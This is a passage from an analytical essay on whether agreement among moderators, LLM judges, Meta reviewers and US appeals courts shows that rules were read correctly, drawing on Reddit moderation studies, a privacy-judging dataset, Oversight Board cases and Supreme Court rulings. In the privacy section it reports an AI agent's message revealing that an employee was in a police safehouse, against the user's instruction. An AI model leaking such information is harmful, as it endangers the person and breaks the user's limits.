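Chen and Zhang recruited 35 people from the Reddit communities r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, where users ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. These participants decided whether to keep or remove comments from their own community. Another 60 people rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. Participants used written rules in half of the study and past cases in the other half. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, did the same tasks.

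The table shows, in percentage points, how much more accurate raters were with past cases than with written rules. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Group | People, binding | People, non-binding | GPT-4 Turbo, binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/Games | +16.0 | not significant | +32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | not significant | +23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3* | +20.0 | +10.6* |
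| Toxicity: had seen toxic posts but never been a target | +16.7 | not significant | +23.6 |
| Toxicity: had seen toxic posts and been a target | +19.1 | not significant | +20.8 |

Binding precedents significantly improved accuracy in four of the five groups, both for people and for the model. The human samples were small. Each participant judged ten cases, and the r/Coronavirus result rests on a single set of ten comments. The four significant p-values for people ranged from 0.010 to 0.045, so none would clearly remain significant after correcting for tests on five groups. But people's accuracy was higher with precedents in all five groups, and the model's results were in the same direction.

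After choosing their precedents, the same participants also gave a non-binding decision of their own, which didn't have to follow from the precedents. In the four groups where binding precedents helped, these non-binding decisions were not significantly more accurate than those of people who had read the rules. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from counting the recorded decisions, not from participants learning what their community wanted. This evidence is indirect, since Chen and Zhang compared each kind of decision with the rules but reported no test of one against the other.

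r/AmItheAsshole showed the reverse pattern, with a significant gain only when participants were free to decide. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators are unusually permissive and tend to leave ambiguous comments up, which would leave less room for precedents to improve on the rules. That might explain the small gain from binding precedents, but it doesn't explain why the same precedents helped people who could ignore them.

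In the process that produced GPT-4 Turbo's gains, the model saw one past case at a time, along with the moderators' decision, and answered "relevant" or "not relevant". A count of past decisions then determined the outcome for the new comment, which the model never judged itself. The prompts for this version did not include the community's rules, so the gains can't have come from a better reading of them. Chen and Zhang could not test non-binding precedents on the model because the 15 cases would not all fit in one prompt.

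A developer would normally provide the rules and the precedents together. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested this setup with Jev and Laya, two models that return a choice or a probability instead of written text. The models received a full list of rules, with or without the five most similar past decisions. Both versions offered the same answer options. If one version had offered only the rules cited in the retrieved cases, the models would have had fewer wrong answers to choose from and could have scored better without applying the rules any better.

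When the options were held fixed, precedents generally helped Jev pick the right rule. With Laya, they often changed how often it found a violation without making it better at telling violations from acceptable posts. So the benefit of precedents depends on the model, even when the model can also read the rules.

### Fidelity to practice and fidelity to text

The reference label for each Reddit comment was what the moderators had done with it. Chen and Zhang randomly chose 10% of the comments, with their labels, as precedents and another 10% for raters to judge. The precedents therefore showed raters how the moderators behaved, and the score measured how well raters predicted that behaviour, which can differ from what the written rules require.

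Suppose the moderators' decisions match their own rules on 80 of 100 comments. Measured against those decisions, a rater who applied the rules perfectly would score 80%, while a rater who used precedents to predict the decisions perfectly would score 100%. Precedents would seem to raise accuracy by 20 points, about as much as they did in the study, but the rater who used them would follow the rules on 20 fewer comments.

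Suppose instead that the moderators apply their rules perfectly and that people who read only the rules misjudge 20 comments in 100. If precedents corrected all those mistakes, accuracy would again rise by 20 points, but this time faithfulness would rise too. Chen and Zhang's results fit either explanation, or a mixture of the two.

The Reddit labels do have some connection to the rules. They come from NormVio, a dataset that Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) describe in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*. The dataset includes a removed comment only if a moderator's reply cited a rule by number or quoted its text. Each removal therefore reflects a moderator's view of what a particular rule required.

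The "keep" labels are weaker evidence. Park and colleagues compared the removed comments with comments that moderators did not remove, matched by post and length of conversation. A moderator may have read and approved a comment that was not removed, but it may also have gone unnoticed or broken a rule that nobody enforces. Park and colleagues found that communities do not enforce most of their rules.

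One comment in Chen and Zhang's materials invites readers to join a chat server for a Roblox game. Suppose a community bans advertising but its moderators overlooked this comment. The reference label would be "keep", so a rater who removed the comment under the advertising rule would be counted wrong, while a rater who kept it by following past cases where the moderators had also overlooked similar invitations would be counted right.

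Moderators also disagree about what their practice should be. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. About 13.5% of the actions were part of cases in which different moderators made conflicting decisions, and bots were involved in nearly half of those actions. Typically, a bot removed a comment and a person restored it.

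Alipour and colleagues treat the last action as the correct one because it determined what stayed on the site. When one human moderator reversed another, the one who made the reversal had served 51 days longer on average. The moderators who reversed decisions may have known the rules better, or may just have had more authority. In either case, a file of precedents that stores only final decisions would omit the dispute.

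The toxicity labels came from personal opinions rather than from applying a rule. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 people how toxic they "personally" found a set of comments. Five people rated each comment, and they disagreed to some extent on 85% of the comments. For each comment, Chen and Zhang averaged the ratings within each of their two groups and rounded the result to a whole number, which became that group's reference label. Because each comment had only five raters, some of these averages must come from very few ratings.

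This put the written rules at a disadvantage because Chen and Zhang used one list of rules, adapted from the survey's guidance, for both groups. Kumar and colleagues found that people who had been targets of toxic content had 48% higher odds of calling a comment toxic, other things being equal. When the two groups label a comment differently, a single verdict based on the shared list can match at most one group's label. Precedents can reflect the difference because they include each group's own ratings.

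### When practice is the right target

For the toxicity task, matching the group's past ratings is a sensible goal. Someone who has been harassed may want a filter that hides what people with similar experiences find toxic, and no written definition has more authority on that question than those people. Moderators' past decisions are also the right target for a tool that warns users when moderators will probably remove their comment, because the tool should predict the moderators' mistakes as well as their good decisions.

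Past decisions can also settle a point that the text leaves open, if the people who made them had the authority to do so. Reddit moderators usually write their community's rules as well as enforce them, so they have a fair claim to that authority. A contractor or language model that labelled cases under a developer's constitution has a much weaker claim.

Past decisions are the wrong standard for judging accuracy when the text is supposed to constrain the people who made them. Nobody could use precedents from r/Games to check whether its moderators follow their own rules, because any habit of ignoring a rule would be part of the standard.

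People can also support a rule but disagree with how moderators apply it. For *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (2023), Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues surveyed 798 members of a Reddit community where people invite others to challenge their opinions. For four of the five rules, more than 70% of members rated their support at 4 or 5 out of 5. But when members judged specific comments that had been reported, the correlation between community opinion and the moderators' decisions was only 0.14 to 0.45, depending on the rule.

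The correlations were only slightly higher when members tried to predict what the moderators had done. Members may have misunderstood the rules, or the moderators may have drifted from them, and the survey doesn't show which. A model that learned from the moderators' past decisions would reproduce many that members reject, even if the rules are popular.

A developer could instead build a file of precedents by asking people for new judgments. Feng, Chen and colleagues propose in *Case Repositories* to collect difficult questions for an AI system and ask experts which facts should affect the answer. A language model then varies those facts to produce new cases, and members of the public judge which kinds of answer are appropriate.

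In a first trial, 20 legal experts discussed requests for legal advice. For a question about a mobile game that sells user data, they wanted to know where the company operated and whether any of its users were children. A file built this way would record considered opinions rather than what moderators happened to do or overlook. Feng and colleagues intend the file to complement a written constitution, but the decisions in it could still conflict with the constitution.

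### Privacy judgments from annotators

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) used past judgments to help LLM judges spot privacy violations by AI agents, which can read a user's files and send messages on the user's behalf. In one scenario, an aid worker asks an agent to email a logistics officer a list of households that need extra rations, with their family sizes and registration numbers. One response sends only that list. Another adds medical notes about malnourished children and a breastfeeding mother. All three annotators preferred the first response.

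The dataset contains 1,350 such pairs of responses, all from scenarios that language models wrote. Tamber and colleagues recruited 599 annotators through Prolific, a website for finding participants for online studies. The annotators marked whether each response leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something relevant. They also chose the better response and explained why.

Annotators had to commit to these answers before seeing any AI analysis. The site then showed them an AI-generated list of the information in each response and the differences between the two, and they could revise their answers. Unlike GPT-4o in the news study, the model that wrote the list did not propose a label or judge whether the details were private. The list could help annotators notice something they had missed, though the details it included might still influence where they looked.

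Agreement between annotators was moderate for leaks (κ = 0.56) but very low for omissions (κ = 0.12). Their raw agreement on omissions was 76%, but they marked omissions in only 16.5% of responses, and this rarity lowers kappa. They also couldn't see the files and messages the agent had consulted, and mostly noticed an omission when the other response contained the missing detail.

Tamber and colleagues then had four LLM judges look for leaks and omissions in new responses to the 200 test scenarios. In one version, each judge also saw two earlier responses to the same scenario with the annotators' labels and comments. With these examples, average kappa between judges rose from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 for omissions, and it rose for all six pairs of judges.

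### The authors' gold labels

To check accuracy, Tamber and colleagues labelled both responses in 30 of the test scenarios themselves, which gave them 60 reference labels for leaks and 60 for omissions. They call these gold labels and describe them as careful and audited. The paper doesn't say how many of them labelled each response, or whether they had already seen the annotators' answers.

The next table gives the average kappa between the judges and the gold labels. The last row shows how well the annotators' majority label matched the gold labels without any LLM judge.

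| What the judge saw | Leaks | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Annotations of the other response only | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Annotations of both responses | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Annotators' majority label, no judge | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The second row is a fairer test than the third. In the third, the judge was given the annotators' labels for the response it was judging, so it could improve by copying them. In the second, it had to infer what people considered private in that situation from the labels for the other response. For example, if annotators had objected to medical notes in one email, the judge could apply that objection to the other. Tamber and colleagues also consider the second version closer to real use, where the judge scores a response that nobody has annotated.

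This check avoids the main limitation of Case Law Grounding, because the annotators supplied the precedents and the authors supplied the gold labels. A judge that learned the annotators' habits would score better only if the authors shared those habits. They often did, since the kappa between the annotators' majority label and the gold labels was 0.62 for leaks. With less careful annotators, the same method might have moved the judges away from the gold labels.

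However, the improvement is modest and the sample is small. With 60 responses, each judge's kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.1, about as large as the average gain in the fairer test. All four judges improved on leaks in that test, but two did slightly worse on omissions. GPT-5.5's kappa for leaks rose from 0.59 to 0.67 when it was given annotations of the other response, but was again 0.59 with annotations of both.

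Agreement between judges also rose more than accuracy did. For leaks, kappa rose by 0.24 between judges but by only 0.09 against the gold labels in the fairer test. The two figures come from different responses, so the comparison is rough, but a developer who used agreement to estimate the gain in accuracy could easily have overestimated it.

The way Tamber and colleagues selected the scenarios also limits the result. They kept a pair of responses only if three language models all found a leak in at least one of them. The study may therefore be missing scenarios in which people would see a leak but the models would not, which are the ones where human judgments would help an LLM judge most.

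The annotations in this study were non-binding: the judge's instructions described them as "guidance, not ground truth". In Chen and Zhang's study, non-binding precedents brought no significant gain in four groups of people. The annotations may have helped more because they were about the same scenario and included reasons, while the Reddit precedents were other comments with only a decision attached. Neither study tested these explanations, and the two studies used different raters and tasks.

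Tamber and colleagues also used the annotations to train small models, rewarding responses that an annotation-guided judge preferred. For one model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, training raised the share of responses with neither a leak nor an omission from 19.1% to 32.6%. The judges that measured this improvement were also given human annotations, so it is mainly evidence that the model moved closer to the annotators' standard. On PrivacyLens, an outside benchmark, the model's leak rate fell from 49.3% to 38.3%. But a language model had determined what counted as sensitive in that benchmark, and Tamber and colleagues criticise its choices.

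### Privacy without a separate text

Tamber and colleagues see human judgment as "part of what defines" privacy violations, as well as a way to identify them. They draw on the theory of contextual integrity, under which a disclosure is appropriate if it fits the expectations of the relationship and setting. For example, a patient's test results can go to a doctor but usually not to an employer. The judge's instructions define a leak as disclosing sensitive information that should be kept private from the recipient, so the judge must know what people expect in order to apply that definition.

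If this view is right, no separate text defines a privacy norm, so annotators who agree on the norm can't be misreading one. An annotator can still overlook a detail, and a panel can fail to represent the people whose information is at stake. The annotators all spoke fluent English and had at least an undergraduate degree. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that privacy norms may legitimately differ between people, in which case combining everyone's preferences into one score would hide real disagreement.

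In some scenarios, annotators could misread the user's instruction. In one, a manager asks an agent to tell the HR director why an employee is absent, but to give only the high-level reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro's message revealed that the employee was in a safehouse under police protection. That message would have broken the instruction even if every annotator had approved of it. Similarly, if a developer's written privacy principle prohibited sharing health information without consent, annotators who all accepted the medical notes in the rations email would be agreeing on a violation.

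## A wrongly banked cartoon and a lost rule at Meta

Raters can also agree on a wrong answer in a working moderation system. This happened twice at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Both mistakes came to light through the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it does not have to follow the Board's wider recommendations.

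In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest as a comment. It showed three officers with batons, apparently kicking and beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it in January 2022. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a collection of pictures that broke Meta's rule on dangerous organisations. Software then removed copies of the cartoon across the platform.

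### A file of precedents that applies itself

Meta calls such a collection a Media Matching Service bank. When reviewers send an image to a bank, software converts it into a string of data called a hash and looks for matching images. A match can lead to deletion, a warning screen or, if reviewers have cleared the image, no action. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also scan old posts. Meta presumably found a 16-month-old comment with three views through a scan of old posts.

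A bank is a file of precedents that leaves even less room for judgment than the binding ones in Chen and Zhang's study, where a rater could reject a past case as not applicable. The software applies the stored decision to every match, and nobody consults the rule again. This saves a lot of work when the decision is right, but a consistency score won't reveal a wrong decision. If Meta had compared the bank's decisions on any two copies of the cartoon, they would have matched because the software applied the same stored decision to both.

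Meta's main safeguard for adding images to a bank under this policy also relied on agreement, because two reviewers had to agree before an image was added. The Board does not report whether two people approved the cartoon, and Meta attributed the mistake to "a human reviewer".

Two reviewers should catch most careless slips. When users later appealed, reviewers upheld the removal of the cartoon in 5 of 215 cases, or 2.3%. If two reviewers each had an independent 2.3% chance of misjudging the image, both would do so about once in 1,850 times. Quite a few mistakes could still get through if Meta banks enough images. A misunderstanding that both reviewers shared, such as taking the parody crest for a gang's emblem, would get through much more often.

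### The 210 successful appeals

Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 won (98%), so two appeal verdicts picked at random would match about 95% of the time. The bank's decisions matched each other even more often, but they gave the opposite answer.

The appeal reviewers were right. Meta later acknowledged that the cartoon broke none of its rules, and the Board agreed. Successful appeals can exaggerate how often a system makes mistakes, because people with a good case may be more likely to appeal. This bias matters less here because all the appeals concerned the same cartoon, although the surrounding posts may have differed.

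A few successful appeals should have been enough to cast doubt on the decision to bank the cartoon. Suppose Meta starts out 99% sure that an image belongs in a bank, and its appeal reviewers overturn 90% of wrong removals and 10% of correct ones. Each successful appeal multiplies the odds of a banking mistake by nine, so four in a row raise the probability of a mistake from 1% to over 98%. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that reviewers err independently, but Meta had 210 successful appeals.

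The cartoon nevertheless stayed in the bank, because taking an image out required a separate review, even after a successful appeal. Meta had an alert for banked images with many successful appeals, and it notified an engineering team around the time of the removal. When the Board raised the case a month later, Meta had still not reviewed the image. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for checking it.

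The user in the Board's case had lost their appeal, but Meta now based the removal on its rule against inciting violence instead of the one on dangerous organisations. A score that recorded only "keep" or "remove" would have counted the two decisions as agreement, although they rested on different rules and Meta later called both wrong. Users who won their appeals had no removal left to challenge, so the mistake reached the Board through one of the few appeals that failed.

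After the Board selected the case, Meta restored the comment and reversed all the remaining removals, along with any penalties on users' accounts.

### Repairs to the banks

The Board made three recommendations. The table shows how Meta answered each one in November 2022 and the status Meta gave it in *Oversight Board recommendations*, a list the company updated in August 2026.

| Recommendation | Meta's answer | Status in August 2026 |
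|---|---|---|
| Reassess banked images that attract many appeals and many successful ones | Implementing in part | Complete |
| Limit the time between flagging a banked image for review and removing it if it breaks no rule | Implementing in part | In progress |
| Publish the rate of wrongly banked content for each policy | No further action | No further updates |

The most promising repair is what Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* calls an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action on matching images until someone has reviewed them. It takes effect after a small number of successful appeals, provided a large enough share of appeals succeed. In the cartoon's case, an alert went off but the removals stood. A circuit breaker would have suspended the stored decision. Meta expected more of its teams to adopt the feature. Once reviewers clear an image,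 they can also move it to an "ignore" bank, which prevents future removals, so a correction can apply as widely as the original mistake.

In a quarterly update the following May, Meta (2023) reported that some banks now required at least three reviewers to agree on the specific violation. An image could still be banked wrongly if all three shared the same misunderstanding. Meta also acknowledged a delay between successful appeals and the removal of images from banks, and hoped to automate that review within the year.

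Meta declared the first recommendation complete that November. The Board's conditions for completion were that Meta tell it what rates of appeal and successful appeal would trigger a review, and confirm publicly that such reviews were active for every bank of violating content. In its November update, Meta (2023) described a working group on common standards but gave neither the rates nor the confirmation, though it may have told the Board the rates privately. The Oversight Board's *H2 2023 Transparency Report* credits Meta with refining the system to reassess such images, but gives no figures on how well it works.

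Meta refused to publish error rates for banked content, arguing that they would give an incomplete picture of a larger system in which a later step may correct an earlier error. The cartoon is weak support for that argument, because the later step corrected the error for 210 users but the image that had caused the removals stayed in the bank.

### The missing exception for Öcalan

The cartoon's removal came from a wrong decision about one image. In the other case, moderators were working without part of the rule.

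Abdullah Öcalan helped found the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that the United States, the European Union and Turkey list as a terrorist organisation. Turkey had held him on a prison island since 1999. Facebook (now Meta) prohibited praise and support for him. In 2017, partly because of international concern about his isolation, the company wrote internal guidance that let users discuss the conditions in which such people are held. The Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation*, published in July 2021, describes how the company lost track of this guidance.

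When Facebook switched to a new review system in 2018, it "inadvertently" failed to transfer the guidance. A copy remained in a training annex, where moderators would have had difficulty finding it. On 25 January 2021, an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Öcalan and urged people to discuss ending his isolation. The user's suggestions included hunger strikes, legal action, reading groups and memes. Facebook's software flagged the post, and on 12 February a moderator removed it as a call to support Öcalan and the PKK. A second moderator also found a violation.

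The Board selected the case on 20 April. While preparing its explanation for the Board, Facebook found the 2017 guidance, and it restored the post on 23 April. The exception had been out of normal use for about three years. In August, the company promised to reinstate it within two weeks.

During those years, moderators may well have agreed with each other more than they would have with the exception in place, because they could remove a post without deciding whether it discussed a prisoner's treatment or supported his cause. Facebook published no figures that would test this. If it had audited moderators against the guidance in the new system, the audit would also have lacked the exception and could have marked the removals as correct.

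### When a second review repeats the mistake

Appeals reveal errors only if the second reviewer can see what the first decision got wrong. Nearly all the people who reviewed the cartoon on appeal saw that it broke no rule. In the Öcalan case, the second moderator upheld the removal, apparently without having been given the exception that would have changed the decision. A safeguard triggered by successful appeals would not have caught that mistake. A low rate of successful appeals may therefore mean that moderators rarely make mistakes, or that both levels of review make the same ones.

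Users couldn't point out the omission because the exception had never appeared in the public rules. The Board criticised this secrecy and argued that public rules help users catch a company's mistakes. Asking the company's policy team might not have helped either, because Facebook had not shared the guidance with the whole team. Drafter review, in which the people who wrote a rule check how others read it, works only if those people know the whole rule.

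The moderators may also have misread the part of the rule they did have. In the Board's view, the post was not "support" even without the 2017 guidance, because the user had not endorsed the PKK, its violence or Öcalan's ideology. But the public rules did not define "support" until June 2021. The company's internal definition included telling an audience to do something that furthers a dangerous organisation's cause, and a moderator might reasonably have thought that a hunger strike for its founder qualified. The exception would have made the case easy, since Facebook found that the post "fell squarely within" the guidance. Without it, the case was closer, and both moderators got it wrong.

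The Board worried that Facebook's automated systems had learned from such mistakes, and recommended excluding them from the training data. Meta declined in its *Case regarding the support of Abdullah Öcalan, founder of the PKK*, explaining that its systems learn from moderators' answers to a set of standard questions, which did not include the lost guidance. It concluded that the loss had not affected the systems. But in the same reply, it said this kind of guidance makes moderators' decisions more accurate. A moderator who lacked the exception could have answered the standard questions wrongly, and those answers could have become training data. Meta did not explain how it had ruled this out.

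### How common such errors are

These cases show that a moderation system can repeat a mistake without its internal checks correcting it, but they don't show how often this happens. The Board chooses which cases to hear. According to Fortune's *Meta's Oversight Board promises to make faster Facebook and Instagram moderation decisions* (2023), users submitted 193,137 cases in the last quarter of 2022, while the Board had published only 35 decisions in its history.

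The Board's own results are no better as an estimate. It overturned Meta in 82% of its 43 decisions in the second half of 2023, but 26 of those were summary decisions, which it issues only when Meta has already reversed itself.

The number of posts affected by these two mistakes is not public. Meta counted the copies of the cartoon it had removed but barred the Board from publishing the figure, saying that the number did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. For the lost guidance, Meta told the Board that it had no technically feasible way to count the wrongful removals. It also did not collect error rates for individual rules within the policy or for exceptions that existed only in internal guidance, so it had no statistic that would have shown that one was missing.

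## Courts that agreed for decades on a disputed reading

Meta's moderators removed the Öcalan post without having the whole rule. Federal judges in the United States have the full statute, hear arguments from both sides and publish their reasons, yet they have agreed for decades on readings that the Supreme Court later rejected.

Twelve regional courts of appeals, known as circuits, hear most federal appeals. A circuit's decisions bind the trial courts in its own region but not the other circuits, so each circuit can read a federal statute for itself. That should make agreement between circuits better evidence than agreement between raters who share a file. Within a circuit, though, a three-judge panel normally has to follow earlier panels' decisions, so once a circuit has adopted a reading, its later decisions add little evidence that the reading is right.

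### The harm test for confidential records

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold "commercial or financial information" that they obtained from someone else and that is "privileged or confidential". The Act doesn't define "confidential". In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit held that business information was confidential only if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in future or cause "substantial harm to the competitive position" of whoever had supplied it.

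Some courts had previously asked only whether the supplier kept the information private and whether the government had promised to do the same. But most other circuits came to follow the 1974 test, according to SCOTUSblog's *Court gives broad meaning to “confidential” in FOIA exemption*. Its early critics included Maier (1983), in *The Case Against National Parks*, a guest article in a Justice Department newsletter.

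In 1992 the D.C. Circuit partly retreated from the harm test it had created in 1974. In *Critical Mass*, it held that information a business had supplied voluntarily was confidential if the business would not customarily release it to the public. It kept the harm test for information the government had required. Most other appeals courts went on applying the 1974 test to both kinds of information, the Congressional Research Service (2019) reported shortly before the Supreme Court ruled. Those courts may have thought the original test was better, or they may have been following one another.

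The case that ended the test, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, began with a South Dakota newspaper's investigation into fraud in SNAP, the federal food assistance programme. The newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture for data on SNAP spending at individual grocery shops. The grocers kept these figures private, and the government had long promised to do the same. But they couldn't show that publication would probably cause substantial competitive harm, so the trial court and the Eighth Circuit ruled for the newspaper.

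The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2019. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for six of the nine justices, looked for the ordinary meaning of "confidential" in 1966, when Congress passed the Act. He found that dictionaries of the period defined it as "private" or "secret", according to the Justice Department's summary of the ruling, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). No dictionary, early case or other usual source mentioned substantial competitive harm. Gorsuch thought the D.C. Circuit had erred by turning to legislative history, the record of a law's passage through Congress, before examining the text, and by then using that history selectively.

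Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, dissented in part. He agreed that the old test "goes too far" but thought some harm was still necessary. He read "confidential" as describing the information itself as well as how its owner kept it. He reasoned that the Act exists to give people information they can't get elsewhere, so a business's secrecy and an official's promise should not be enough to defeat a request. Breyer would have sent the case back for a decision on whether publication would cause "genuine harm" to the grocers' business. Gorsuch replied that the dissenters' dictionary definitions came from the classification of national security secrets, and that the rest of their case was a policy argument.

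The table shows what each reading requires before an agency can withhold business information.

| Reading of "confidential" | Owner keeps it private | Government promised secrecy | Harm from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| *National Parks*, 1974 | Not a separate condition | Not a separate condition | Substantial competitive harm, or harm to the government's ability to obtain information |
| *Critical Mass*, 1992, for voluntary submissions | Required | Not a separate condition | None |
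| Supreme Court majority, 2019 | Required | Left open | None |
| Partial dissent, 2019 | Required | As in the majority's reading | Genuine harm to the owner's business |

All nine justices therefore rejected the test that most of the circuits had applied, but they split six to three over what should replace it. The choice of replacement depended heavily on a preference for dictionary definitions. The rejection did not, since Breyer gave much more weight to the Act's purpose and also rejected the old test.

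An agreement score would not have shown the change, because two trial courts in circuits that followed *National Parks* would probably have agreed both before and after June 2019, first that the government had to release the SNAP data and then that it could withhold it.

### Insurance commissions and honest government

In *McNally*, the Court rejected a reading that the circuits shared even more widely, and the argument against that reading was weaker. Howard Hunt, chairman of the Democratic Party in Kentucky, effectively chose the agencies that sold the state insurance. He let one agency keep the state's business if it shared its commissions above $50,000 a year with other agencies he named. Between 1975 and 1979, it paid $851,000 to 21 agencies. About $200,000 of this went to a company that Charles McNally owned on paper but Hunt and James Gray, a state official, controlled.

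Federal prosecutors charged Gray and McNally with mail fraud, which means using the post to carry out a fraud. The statute covers "any scheme or artifice to defraud, or for obtaining money or property" by false pretences. The prosecutors' main theory was that the scheme had defrauded citizens of an "intangible right" to have the state's affairs conducted honestly. They did not allege that Kentucky had paid too much for its insurance. A jury convicted both men, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions.

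In the Supreme Court's *McNally v. United States* (1987), Justice Byron White acknowledged that every appeals court to consider the question had accepted that a fraud need not aim at money or property. The dissent's footnotes cite such cases from eleven of the twelve circuits, and *McNally* itself came from the remaining one. The oldest of these appeals decisions, from 1941, concerned a member of a Louisiana public board who took kickbacks on a refinancing that had made the board money. The rest date from 1973 or later.

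White and six other justices nevertheless reversed the convictions. White argued that "to defraud" commonly meant cheating someone out of property, and cited a 1924 decision that defined it that way. He conceded that the word "or" made it "arguable" that a scheme to defraud didn't have to involve money or property. But Congress had added the phrase about money or property in 1909, after the Court held that the statute covered false promises about the future as well as lies about existing facts. White read the addition as confirming that holding, not as creating a separate crime.

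White then applied the rule of lenity, under which a court chooses the harsher of two rational readings of a criminal statute only if Congress has clearly required it. The broad reading left the limits of the crime unclear and involved the federal government in setting ethical standards for state officials. If Congress wanted to go further, he wrote, "it must speak more clearly than it has."

Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting with Sandra Day O'Connor, had textual arguments too. The statute lists its prohibitions as alternatives, so a limit in one need not apply to another. An 1897 law dictionary defined defrauding someone as including "to deprive him of a right by deception or artifice". The Court had also long held that a conspiracy "to defraud the United States" could consist of obstructing the government's work by trickery, without costing it any money. The 1924 decision that White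 quoted had helped establish this. White answered that the conspiracy statute protected the government itself, while Congress had written the mail-fraud statute to protect people's property.

The justices in *Argus Leader* unanimously rejected the old test, but those in *McNally* were divided. Seven thought the appeals courts had misread the statute, and two thought they had read it correctly. The majority's reading became law because the Supreme Court has the last word. That authority doesn't show that the majority read the statute better than the appeals judges did.

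### Twelve courts or two

Stevens also treated the agreement itself as a reason to keep the interpretation. He wrote, "The quality of this Court's work is most suspect when it stands alone." He said he would not have joined in rejecting such a consistent interpretation even if he had doubted it. O'Connor joined the rest of his dissent but not this part.

The circuits' agreement was stronger evidence for their reading the more independently they reached it. Suppose two readings start out equally likely, and each of twelve courts has an independent 60% chance of choosing the right one. If all twelve choose the same reading, the odds that it is right are (0.6/0.4)<sup>12</sup>, or about 130 to 1. If ten of the courts simply followed the first two, the odds are (0.6/0.4)<sup>2</sup>, or 2.25 to 1.

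The opinions contain signs of both herding and independent reasoning. The Sixth Circuit relied on a line of decisions from other circuits when it upheld the *McNally* convictions. The Seventh Circuit, in a case about a judge who had solicited loans from lawyers, wrote that the idea of intangible rights was "too well established in the courts of appeals for us to disturb", which comes close to saying that it was following the other courts. But the same opinion also argued independently that a public official has a duty of loyalty to the public, and that hiding important facts from people owed such a duty is deceit, which is one of the ordinary meanings of fraud.

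The real odds probably lie between the two figures. Published reasons help because a later court can test and reject them, as reviewers could at the machine-learning conference. But the twelve circuits had read one another's opinions, so their readings were not independent.

### Whether a later Congress is the drafter

Congress took up White's invitation in 1988 by enacting Section 1346, which a later Justice Department brief describes as a response to *McNally*. The section provides that a scheme to defraud includes one "to deprive another of the intangible right of honest services". This restored much of the appeals courts' reading, though not obviously all of it. Earlier prosecutions had also covered schemes to cast fictitious votes and to obtain people's private information, which the new definition doesn't mention.

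The amendment doesn't prove that the appeals courts had been right and the Supreme Court wrong. The mail-fraud statute dates from 1872, 116 years before the amendment, so the members of Congress who passed Section 1346 had no special knowledge of what their predecessors had meant by "defraud", but they had the authority to decide what the statute would cover from then on. Stevens and White, who disagreed about almost everything else in the case, both accepted that Congress could change the result by amending the law.

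Congress's 1988 law is also compatible with either view of the old text. Members may have thought the Court had misread the statute, or they may have accepted White's reading and disliked the result. Even if they believed the old text already protected honest government, they would have needed to amend it because the Court had ruled otherwise.

Congress's new definition did not end the argument either. The Congressional Research Service's *Bribery, Kickbacks, and Self-Dealing* describes honest-services fraud as a source of contention between the courts and Congress for years. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited the definition to bribes and kickbacks. Even when a legislature directly addresses a disputed reading, its words may need interpreting.

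A legislature's silence is even weaker evidence that a reading is correct. In *Argus Leader*, the newspaper argued that Congress had implicitly approved the harm test by amending the Freedom of Information Act without removing it, and by using similar language in other laws. SCOTUSblog reports that the majority was not persuaded. Stevens had made a related argument in *McNally*, quoting a scholar who found that every revision of the mail-fraud statute had enlarged it. White's history of the statute weakens that argument, because the last substantive revision was in 1909, decades before most of the appeals decisions that Congress was supposed to have approved.

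A developer that rewrites a disputed line of its constitution acts much like the 1988 Congress. The new wording governs future cases, whether or not the raters had understood the old one. Rewriting the line does not necessarily establish what the old wording meant. Some of the people who wrote it may still work there and can explain what they meant, which nobody could do for the statute of 1872.

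### Conventions that drafters do not share

Judges can also agree because they share reading habits that the people who write statutes do not. Gluck and Bressman's *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013) surveyed 137 congressional staff who drafted legislation, and more than half said that drafters rarely or never used dictionaries. Judges who all consult the same dictionary may therefore agree on a meaning that no drafter had in mind, much as He and colleagues' models agreed more once they shared a reading strategy.

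This bears on *Argus Leader*, where both sides cited dictionaries for the meaning of "confidential" and Gorsuch relied on them for what the word conveyed in 1966. The survey doesn't show that he got the meaning wrong. Its respondents worked in Congress more than forty years after the Act passed, and drafters who never open a dictionary may still use words in their ordinary senses. A judge could also defend using dictionaries by saying that people have to obey the law as they would normally understand it, whatever its drafters were thinking. But a judge who says this is no longer claiming to recover the drafters' intention, so a developer who wants to know what its own authors meant can't rely on that defence.

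### When practice settles a meaning

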